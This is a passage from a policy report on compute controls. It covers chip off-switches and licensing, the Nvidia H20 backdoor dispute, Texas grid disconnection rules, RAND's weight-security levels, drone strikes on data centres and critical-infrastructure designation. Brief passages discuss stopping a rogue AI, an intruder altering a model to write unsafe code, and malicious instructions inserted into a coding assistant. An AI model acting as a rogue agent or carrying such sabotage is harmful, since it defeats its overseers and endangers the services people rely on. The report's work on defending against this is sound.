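They also have to know whom to call. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a US National Security Council committee responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack.

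The last resorts for stopping a rogue AI are very destructive. In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examines three options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and with global reach: shutting down the internet, deploying a specialised AI against the rogue one, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics. The pulse could damage the electronics on which hospitals and power grids depend.

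No country has settled who would decide to turn compute off. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists basic questions that are still open, including who should control an off-switch, when they should use it, how far AI can spread before a switch becomes useless, and how to prevent a hostile AI from using the switch to shut down other AI systems.

### How a switch could harm essential services

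The main objection to remote disabling is that a switch able to stop misuse could also shut down a hospital or a control room through error, attack or coercion.

The risks depend on what a chip does when communication fails. A licensed chip stops if it receives no signal from the licensing office, so a flood there could eventually shut down a water company that has broken no rule. An attacker could get the same result by keeping the office offline for long enough. A chip that stops only on command keeps running if communication fails, which is safer for the water company. But an attacker who stole the key that signs the commands could stop many chips at once.

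Even if the technology worked as intended, a government that controlled renewals could use them for coercion. During a trade dispute, it could threaten to withhold them from an importing country, including its hospitals and banks. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disabling, and expects many states to reject remote disabling however well engineers solve the technical problems.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

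China raised this fear on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track the company's H20 chips and turn them off remotely. The United States had again allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China that same month. The regulator told Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a system) and provide supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* quotes the regulator as saying that Nvidia's chips had "serious security issues". It also reports that the regulator referred to demands by American lawmakers. Members of Congress had introduced the first Chip Security Act two months earlier.

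Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. On 5 August it made a fuller case in a blog post, which Sun (2025) attributes to its chief security officer, David Reber. Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that it also urged American policymakers to drop their proposals.

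Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a "gift to hackers" because it would create a single point of failure. The post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses Nvidia's GPUs. It accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but compares a hard-wired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

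Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It let the government read encrypted messages using stored copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws, and the government abandoned the programme after a fierce backlash.

Nvidia's strongest objection is the single point of failure, which an openly announced licensing system would also have. Its list of equipment is less persuasive, since a licensing rule could cover only large data-centre chips and exempt CT scanners. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also inexact, because that chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a chip licence threatens whether a service keeps running. The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison for location checks, partly because they need no new hardware, but that reason would not apply to an off-switch built into the chip.

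China could not easily check the denial. Even if Nvidia let Chinese experts inspect its firmware, they would still have to trust that every chip ran the version they had seen.

Three months later, China went further and told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (Reuters, in Free Malaysia Today, 2025, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* adds that officials would decide case by case on projects further along, and describes the policy as an effort to remove foreign technology from critical infrastructure. In June 2026, Beijing was drafting a five-year plan, worth about $295 billion, for a national network of data centres with 80% domestic technology (Constantin, 2026,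 *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

It is unclear how much the fear of a kill switch contributed to these decisions. Beijing was already promoting domestic chips and might have restricted foreign ones anyway. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned in November 2026 that chip shortages could delay or reduce their expansion. The shortages were due partly to Beijing's policy and partly to new American restrictions. A real off-switch in American chips would give China a stronger argument for accepting such shortages.

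### Making a switch harder to abuse

One reply to the objection is to divide control among several key holders. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences might need approval from every government in a group, or from a majority of them.

If five governments must all approve each renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, while under majority rule three would have to refuse. Majority rule also makes accidental shutdowns less likely. If each government independently has a 1% chance of being unable to respond on a given day, a unanimous renewal fails about 5% of the time and a majority renewal about once in 100,000. No one has worked out a detailed system of this kind. Five allies might also still act together against an importing country.

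A gradual slowdown would give operators time to react, whereas a sudden fall to 1% performance is close to an outage for many services. For example, a chip could issue a warning a month before its licence ran out, then lose a tenth of its speed each week. A bank could use that time to contact the issuer or move its fraud checks elsewhere. But someone misusing the chip would have the same time, so a gradual slowdown suits licence disputes better than emergencies.

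Governments could also exempt a limited number of chips in essential services from shutdown, as they could from workload checks. Officials would need to grant these exemptions before a crisis. Many essential services share chips with ordinary customers, so a cloud provider would first have to move those services to separate chips.

The law could restrict who may trigger a shutdown and why. For example, it could require a court order except in a declared emergency, end each emergency order after 48 hours unless a judge renewed it, and make the government publish its reasons. Lawmakers can also decline to create the power, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct officials to require a kill switch. Legal limits bind a government that obeys its own courts. They would not reassure a foreign buyer who distrusted that government, or stop someone who stole the key from using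 it.

### Forced disconnection in Texas

Texas already has a version of several of these safeguards, though it adopted them to protect the power grid rather than to control AI. Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, lets the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), have large users' electricity cut off or reduced in an emergency.

The best-known threshold in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* is 75 megawatts at a single site, enough to run and cool about 58,000 H100s. The state's Public Utility Commission may set it lower. Under the bill and the commission's later rules, the threshold does not apply to every kind of disconnection.

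| Measure | Which customers | When it applies | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run backup generators or cut demand | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose backup generators can meet at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market | Reasonable notice; no breach of emissions limits |
| Forced disconnection | Customers on high-voltage transmission lines who connected after 31 December 2025, whatever their size | When utilities must cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout | The utility consults the customer where feasible |
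| Paid reduction | Volunteers using at least 75 megawatts | Before an expected emergency | At least 24 hours' notice |
| Full disconnection of a site that shares a grid connection with an existing power plant | New sites of at least 75 megawatts | During a grid emergency | Within 30 minutes, without payment |

Before they connect a customer, utilities must arrange for any equipment needed for forced disconnection, so they don't have to improvise during a blackout. The law exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities from this measure. Neither exemption mentions the services that run inside a data centre. A hospital could therefore keep its own electricity and still lose an AI service if its provider's site was disconnected and the backup power failed.

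The state applied the rules firmly in the first dispute over a shared connection. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre, developed with Google, that would share a connection with a 265.5-megawatt wind farm and another data centre. ERCOT wanted both data centres, a total load of 525.5 megawatts, to disconnect in an emergency. The companies objected that this was twice what the wind farm could supply.

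The commission sided with ERCOT in July 2026. If only one data centre disconnected, the other could use the wind farm's power and leave none for the public grid. The companies also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated that as a commercial risk the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection. But it granted them 60 minutes' warning "when practicable" and a review of the conditions within three to five years.

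In Texas, ERCOT can order sites to use their backup power only during a shortage, which engineers can measure, and only after trying other remedies. An AI off-switch would lack such a measurable trigger, because officials would have much less agreed-upon evidence for deciding whether a system was dangerous.

Disconnecting a site from the grid also doesn't necessarily stop its computing. A site with enough backup generators can keep running, and the owners of the site in the wind-farm case were building 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines nearby. Backup power is good for a hospital whose records are stored there, but it makes grid disconnection a poor way to stop a dangerous AI system unless someone shuts off the generators too.

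### Later grid rules

Grid operators also need data centres to stay connected unless asked to disconnect. Many sites protect their equipment by leaving the grid when the voltage dips, and if several large ones do so at once, the sudden fall in demand can destabilise the grid. In July 2026 Texas approved "ride-through" rules to keep them connected during brief disturbances, as DiGangi reports in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (2026). An industry representative called the rules a "dangerous precedent" and threatened to sue if similar ones affected her members, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. A commission official replied that regulating a data centre's electrical equipment doesn't regulate the data centre, just as rules on home wiring don't regulate homeowners.

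The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) also describes an option in Texas that lets a large new site connect to the grid if ERCOT may reduce its electricity use when local lines are overloaded.

In August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of proposed data centres and a pause on new connections, which limits the growth of compute without switching anything off. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Requests to connect had reached 474 gigawatts, nearly four times the average electricity use of all US industry. In September the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted general connection standards, having softened its March proposal by dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened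 rules on data center interconnection*).

Federal rules are less advanced. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform how they connect large users, but its orders did not change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. PJM, the operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, is developing a "non-firm" service for users beside power plants, as described in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). Non-firm customers accept that PJM may interrupt their supply. The terms were not final in June, according to Holland & Knight (2026). If PJM completes the service, a data-centre company could use it for training runs, which can resume from a saved version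 of the model, and pay for firm supply to the machines that serve hospitals.

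## Protecting AI data centres as critical infrastructure

An attacker could shut down a data centre without warning, whereas a grid operator that disconnects one in an emergency follows published rules and reconnects it afterwards. An attacker could also leave the site running and steal what it holds. Governments can respond to these threats by treating large data centres as critical infrastructure, which brings official help and, in some countries, legal duties.

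### What an attacker could want

Model weights may be the most valuable thing in an AI data centre. ARI says they cost billions of dollars to develop. A thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, on chips that no cloud provider monitors, so one theft could undo much of what thresholds and customer checks achieve.

A rival can copy an AI model without breaking into a data centre, by putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training its own on the answers. This is called distillation. In April 2026 the White House science office warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models this way. Guards and locks can't prevent it, because the questions arrive the same way as any customer's.

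A saboteur might destroy equipment or only slow it down. ARI cites a claim that losing 0.1% of the data packets between chips can stall a training run. Sabotage that is hard to detect could do more harm. If an intruder altered a model so that it occasionally wrote unsafe code, users might not notice for months, because a model's answers vary anyway.

An attacker may also want leverage over the people who depend on a data centre. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, hosts some of the US military's work and also serves banks and delivery companies. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that after Iran struck AWS sites in March 2026, Iran's Fars News Agency said the aim in Bahrain was to identify the sites' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". AWS declined to comment on the claim.

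### Staff, software, cooling and foreign parts

The simplest way to attack an AI data centre is through an employee or contractor with the right access, who can copy files or let somebody else in. Attackers can also use the software updates that a data centre installs from its many suppliers. An attacker who corrupts one update may reach every customer that installs it.

The control systems for a data centre's power and cooling get less attention than its servers. Chips must slow down or stop soon after their cooling fails. An attacker who reached the cooling controls could shut down a site without touching its servers. Suppliers often maintain these systems remotely, which gives an intruder a possible way in.

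Foreign components add to the problem because the buyer may not know who can access them. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, recommends tracing where all power, cooling, control, security and network equipment is designed, built, programmed, updated and serviced, and who ultimately owns each supplier. Equipment with a domestic label may still pose a risk if its firmware comes from abroad. WilmerHale also warns about foreign investors and customers.

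A foreign company that can update a data centre's cooling controller from abroad has something close to an off-switch, even if no one designed it as one. This American concern resembles China's concern about the H20 chip.

Countries can also restrict supplies to harm their rivals. ARI points to China's restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and notes that large power transformers can take months or years to replace.

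### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights. It defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
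| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer can make its model weights harder to steal by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which a thief could copy in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, giving security staff a fair chance of noticing it.

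The levels measure protection against theft and are of little use for judging whether a site would survive an air strike or a long power cut. The two aims can conflict, because weights are harder to steal if they sit in one heavily guarded building, but a service is more likely to survive the loss of a building if copies of them exist in several countries.

Guarding data centres also does little to protect research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of these secrets can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and proposes a separate set of five security levels.

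Outsiders have only indirect evidence of which security levels the AI laboratories meet. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said these levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic came fairly close to stating its own in May 2025, when it adopted a security standard that included limits on outgoing traffic. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That roughly matches level 3, though it is the company's own goal rather than the result of an outside test.

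Level 5 still seems to be years away. In August 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national programme to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026 as a first attempt to write down the requirements. A version updated in June lists 43 controls and aims for 2028 or 2029. It begins with controls for buildings, hardware and staffing because developers must plan these years ahead. A data centre designed today without those controls may never reach level 5, however good its software becomes.

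### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn reports that these are thought to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. The Emirates region lost two of its three zones at once, so customers' standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Such plans assume that zones fail more or less independently. If each zone were down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least two would be down together only 0.03% of the time. That calculation does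 not apply when a military campaign targets all of them.

Recovery was slow. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In September it told customers it was "unable to restore" data held only in one of the Emirates zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Data held only in Bahrain was also lost, where the damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what AWS designs its services to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

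In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Ukraine called the campaign a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites. After the first strike, connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). The strikes made it harder for Russians to send email, make payments and find their way around, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

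The three sites housed all of Yandex's working supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100s. Yandex has not said whether the machines were damaged. If they were, sanctions and export controls would make the chips slow and expensive to replace, so restricting chip sales can also increase the harm from an air strike.

Days later drones hit a data centre at Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The bank reported no disruption, possibly because the site was unfinished; the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as still under construction. Some commentators instead took the lack of disruption as proof of better protection, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Russia had already taken a harder line on security than most countries. Under an August decree, the state can take over the running of poorly protected facilities.

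Fences, cameras and access controls are meant to stop intruders on the ground. Data centres are also exposed to attack from the air because they are large, cannot move, and often have chillers and generators in the open. One former US official told the Guardian that sites in the Middle East might need missile defence. For most customers, a backup in another region is far cheaper than defending a site this way.

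Digital attacks leave less public evidence, partly because a company may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. In July 2025 somebody inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. ARI says the code failed to run only because it contained a syntax error. In October 2026 attackers took control of refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until shops had to throw food away. The two cases show how far a corrupted update can reach and what attackers can do with remote access to cooling, although neither was an attack on a data centre. US agencies cited by WilmerHale say state-backed hackers are already gaining access to critical infrastructure networks for use in a future crisis.

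### What designation does in Britain, the EU and the United States

An industry designated as critical infrastructure usually gets a lead agency, a channel for sharing information about threats, and priority for help in an emergency. It may also have to meet minimum security standards and report incidents.

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, giving them the same status as energy and water. It set up a team of senior officials to watch for threats, give operators priority access to the security agencies and coordinate the response to an incident. The designation put no legal duties on operators, but the government proposed such duties in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025.

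The EU regulates data centres through its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024.

| | Britain (bill as introduced) | EU (NIS2) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 if the owner is the only user | Medium and large companies that sell data-centre or cloud services | No AI sector; cloud companies belong to the information technology sector |
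| Incident reports | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report within a month | 72 hours under a 2022 law, once the detailed rule is in force |
| Security baselines | Binding | Binding | Mostly voluntary |
| Largest fines | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | None for designation alone |

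The British bill's one-megawatt threshold is enough power for about 1,000 H100s, so the bill covers data centres much smaller than those used for frontier AI. NIS2's definition of a data-centre service excludes a company's private data centres, so a frontier developer that trained models only in its own buildings could fall outside that category. The AI Act's security duties would still apply to its systemic-risk models.

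Britain and the EU have chosen to regulate data centres as buildings or services, regardless of what runs in them. ARI's broader proposal for the US would make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, including model developers, data centres, chip design and manufacture, and the platforms that deliver models to users.

The United States has 16 designated critical infrastructure sectors. Companies in them can get incident response, security software and current threat intelligence from the government, often free, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). In its August 2026 report, ARI asked the president to add AI by memorandum and appoint a lead agency, which would coordinate security standards and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. The intelligence services would assess threats to the sector and share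 what they could with industry. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups were still lobbying for designation in late November.

### Does AI pass the four tests?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for a new sector:

1. Its assets provide a common function to the economy, government or society.
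2. Disruption would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not manage the risks adequately.
4. The sector would gain from the coordination that designation brings.

ARI argues that AI passes all four. The first is harder than it looks because many data centres do both AI and ordinary cloud work, as two of the three Yandex sites did. Most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, where an American lead agency has no authority.

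ARI cites the Iranian strikes as evidence on the second test. The strikes did serious harm, but most of the reported damage came from the loss of ordinary cloud services, such as payment systems and databases. They are therefore good evidence for protecting data centres but weaker evidence for creating a separate AI sector. Better evidence for a separate sector would be an outage in which a widely used model failed while the rest of the cloud kept working, and a hospital or bank could not operate without the model.

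AI does best on the third test. Existing American rules screen foreign investment, restrict foreign access to sensitive data and control chip exports, but nobody is responsible for the whole industry's security. Poisoned training data and stolen weights also have no close equivalent in sectors such as water. AI plausibly meets the fourth test for the same reason. If one developer discovers a new way of stealing weights, its few competitors need to know quickly, but they may not trust one another enough to share the details without a government agency as intermediary.

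A recent precedent weakens ARI's case. The government considered adding space systems and the bioeconomy to the list of critical infrastructure sectors but left both out when it renewed the list in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. ARI replies that space had regulators with real authority, which AI lacks, and that AI's risks are new. This reply is reasonable for the bioeconomy but less convincing for space, because ARI's own main argument is that AI has become part of nearly every other sector.

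### The case against a new sector

The most practical objection to a separate AI sector is that it would overlap with existing ones. A power company with a compromised AI system, for example, could end up reporting to one agency about its grid and another about its model. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects at least the frontier models to be covered one day, but that the information technology and telecommunications sectors could cover them. He also predicts that agencies will fight over who is in charge. ARI wants CISA to lead because it already manages eight sectors and works across government, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in AI under President Trump.

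Compliance costs depend on which duties follow. Incident reporting is fairly cheap. When CISA proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it estimated that industry would pay about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $4,400 for each of some 316,000 organisations. Binding baselines could cost far more, particularly if they required level 4 or 5. That requirement would be reasonable for a company that stores frontier weights but excessive for a small data centre that hosts a hospital's appointment system.

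Designation could also protect the companies that already dominate the market. ARI's plan would give priority to the most important companies, and it mentions public financing and faster construction permits. Amazon and Google would probably qualify, while a new competitor might have to meet the same baselines without the same help. A government could reduce this advantage by tying baselines to what a site holds and offering free services to smaller operators first.

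Critics also fear surveillance. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that designation would mainly help companies and federal police share information about people who oppose AI. Threats against data centres are a legitimate police concern, but opposition to a planned building is ordinary politics, so a memorandum could limit information sharing to specific threats of violence or intrusion.

A narrower American designation that covered large data centres, as Britain's does, would avoid much of the argument. It would cover the assets that have come under attack without requiring a definition of AI. It would not cover poisoned or distilled models, which need rules for developers.

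### What legal footing it would give compute controls

Designating data centres as critical infrastructure would help some of the mechanisms in earlier sections. A lead agency would need a list of the most important data centres, which could be the start of a register of large clusters. Security baselines could require tamper-evident seals or attestation, and could set rules for protecting the register. In the EU, national authorities can already inspect important data-centre companies on site, but only to check security, and they have no mandate to ask what the chips are used to train.

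An American memorandum designating AI data centres as critical infrastructure would do less, because the president can name a sector but generally needs an act of Congress to impose new binding duties on private companies. ARI asks Congress for powers to set baselines. Designation would not create a compute threshold, require identity checks on cloud customers or authorise anyone to measure a workload. Export licences already have a separate legal basis.

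The 2022 reporting law generally bars regulators from using a company's incident report to take action against it, because companies would otherwise be reluctant to report. A verifier who wanted to punish an illegal training run would therefore need other evidence.

Designation is also hard to reconcile with remote disabling, because it treats a data centre as something that must keep running. An operator could cite its designated status as a reason to refuse or delay a shutdown order. The British bill partly addresses this by letting ministers direct regulated organisations to act against cyber threats to national security. That power might support an order to isolate a hacked data centre, but it would be a doubtful basis for stopping a dangerous training run at a site that was working normally. A law on shutdowns would have to specify whether the duty to shut down overrides the duty to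 keep running, and who would maintain dependent services, such as a hospital's, in the meantime.

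## Compute controls at power, water, health and finance operators

Most infrastructure operators use far less compute than training a frontier model requires. Compute controls can still affect them because operators rent from the same cloud providers and buy the same chips as AI developers. The effect depends largely on where an operator runs its AI.

### What operators use AI for and where it runs

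Operators mainly use two kinds of AI. Predictive models learn from sensor readings and estimate things like tomorrow's electricity demand or when a pump will fail. Staff use language models to draft reports, search documents and write code. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, reports that predictive models are mostly found in the systems that run machinery and language models mostly in business networks.

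The table shows typical arrangements. Many operators use all three.

| Where the AI runs | Typical uses | If the outside connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Office assistants, demand forecasts, fraud checks | The operator loses the service |
| The operator's own data centre | Predicting maintenance from plant records, advising control-room staff | The AI keeps running unless it needs something from its supplier |
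| Isolated equipment beside the machinery | Spotting faults, balancing loads, keeping a process in a safe state | Nothing changes |

Energy companies have long used machine learning to analyse data from sensors, meters and power plants. ARI reports that generative AI is now also used for grid planning, permits and operations, and that banks use AI for fraud detection, trading, lending and customer service. In health care, NHS England agreed in 2026 to give Microsoft's Copilot assistant to half a million clinicians and support staff (Lowden and Pye, 2026, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*).

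An operator may depend on the cloud without having planned to, because some industrial devices now have built-in AI that needs an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers where their models run and whether the product can work on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

### Dependence on a few cloud providers

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Within an hour, the tracking site Downdetector had received reports from 74 countries and territories, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). Microsoft blamed a fault from an earlier network upgrade that surfaced after a later change, and ruled out a cyberattack. It announced that services were fully restored on 14 November, about a day and a half after the outage began.

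Almost every NHS trust lost email during the Microsoft outage, according to *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026). Some staff went back to paper records, and hospitals cancelled some appointments and operations, including caesareans. Police could not receive crime reports online. *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage* (Marshall, 2026) reports that pharmacies lost access to NHS email, which made it harder to reach GP practices. Emergency departments stayed open. A minister told Parliament there had been "no major critical service impacts", but accepted that a longer outage could have been more serious.

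Losing email did not always affect patients. A Toronto hospital network reported that care continued as normal, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Northern Ireland's health service does not rely mainly on Microsoft, so comparing its cancellations with England's would help show how much harm using a different supplier prevents.

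In one of the worst reported cases of injury, the Microsoft outage stopped an email alert about chlorine at a German hotel, and 15 guests were poisoned (Paganini, 2026, *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine*). An alarm like this needs almost no computing power, but it failed because it depended on a cloud service.

Researchers have better measurements for an earlier failure, in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers worldwide. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to find disruptions at 759 US hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. About 58% of those services were either nonclinical or impossible to categorise, so the total overstates the known effect on patients. Although this was a software failure rather than a cloud outage, it also shows how one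 supplier's mistake can disrupt services at hundreds of hospitals.

Cloud outages have also affected banks. An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted about 15 hours and disrupted hundreds of companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). Navy Federal, Truist and Chime were among them, according to American Banker's *Navy Federal, Truist, Chime among victims of AWS outage*. A year later, a power failure at Google Cloud coincided with disruption to cash withdrawals and transfers at the digital bank Revolut, according to Digital Journal's *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks* (2026).

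Attacks caused few of the large cloud outages in 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes most of them to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and cites a survey that puts the average cost of a serious outage at $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, a 15-hour outage would cost a company nearly $28 million, though an average for businesses is a poor measure of the harm at a hospital or water company.

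An operator can guard against outages by using several providers, but two services that look separate may share a weakness. The Microsoft outage also affected some services involving Anthropic's chatbot Claude, so a hospital that kept Claude as a backup for Copilot might have lost both.

Governments may not know which services depend on which provider. After the outage, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said the government had been unable to tell her committee how much it spent on IT and digital services, or with whom (UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026)). A regulator with so little information could not predict which hospitals would be affected if it ordered a provider to suspend a customer.

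### Rules for use and rules for scale

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk based on their use. One category covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that monitors water pressure could qualify, but software used only for cybersecurity does not. Other categories include systems that prioritise emergency calls and systems that assess people's credit, except those used to detect fraud.

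The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and robustness, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The operator must assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. They will now apply to the critical infrastructure category from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Some older systems may therefore stay outside the rules for decades.

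The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary but more specific. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control systems. They want a person involved when AI influences the control of machinery. They also advise operators to send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access, and to sign contracts that let the operator decide when to disable an AI feature.

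Financial rules cover dependence on technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical, inspect it and impose daily penalties. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has had a similar regime since January 2025, which applies to a supplier once the Treasury designates it.

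None of these rules depends on the amount of compute used to train a model, so they can give very different results from a compute threshold. The table compares the results for three systems that a water company might use.

| System | Above the EU compute threshold? | In the EU's high-risk category? |
|---|---|---|
| A small model that controls chlorine | No | Probably |
| A frontier model that drafts letters | Yes | No |
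| A frontier model that controls chlorine | Yes | Probably |

Both kinds of rule are useful for the third system, because the developer knows how it trained and tested the model and the water company knows what happens if the dose is wrong. The AI Act partly connects them by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models.

Under most compute controls, a water company would not be a monitored customer. Heim and colleagues exclude services that provide access to ready-made models, so their scheme would not cover a hospital that uses Copilot.

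### A grid operator under six controls

A hypothetical regional grid operator in an EU country uses two AI models. One predicts electricity demand, and the other, a dispatch adviser, suggests which power stations should raise or lower their output. Staff check each forecast before transferring it to the isolated control centre, and every change the adviser suggests needs their approval.

| | Forecasting model | Dispatch adviser |
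|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | An American provider's data centre in Frankfurt | The control centre, with no outside connection |
| Chips | 8 rented H100s | 8 H100s, bought for about $270,000 |
| Size | 200 million parameters | 30 billion parameters |
| Training | By the operator, every week, on 10 billion tokens | By a supplier, once, on 15 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each time | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

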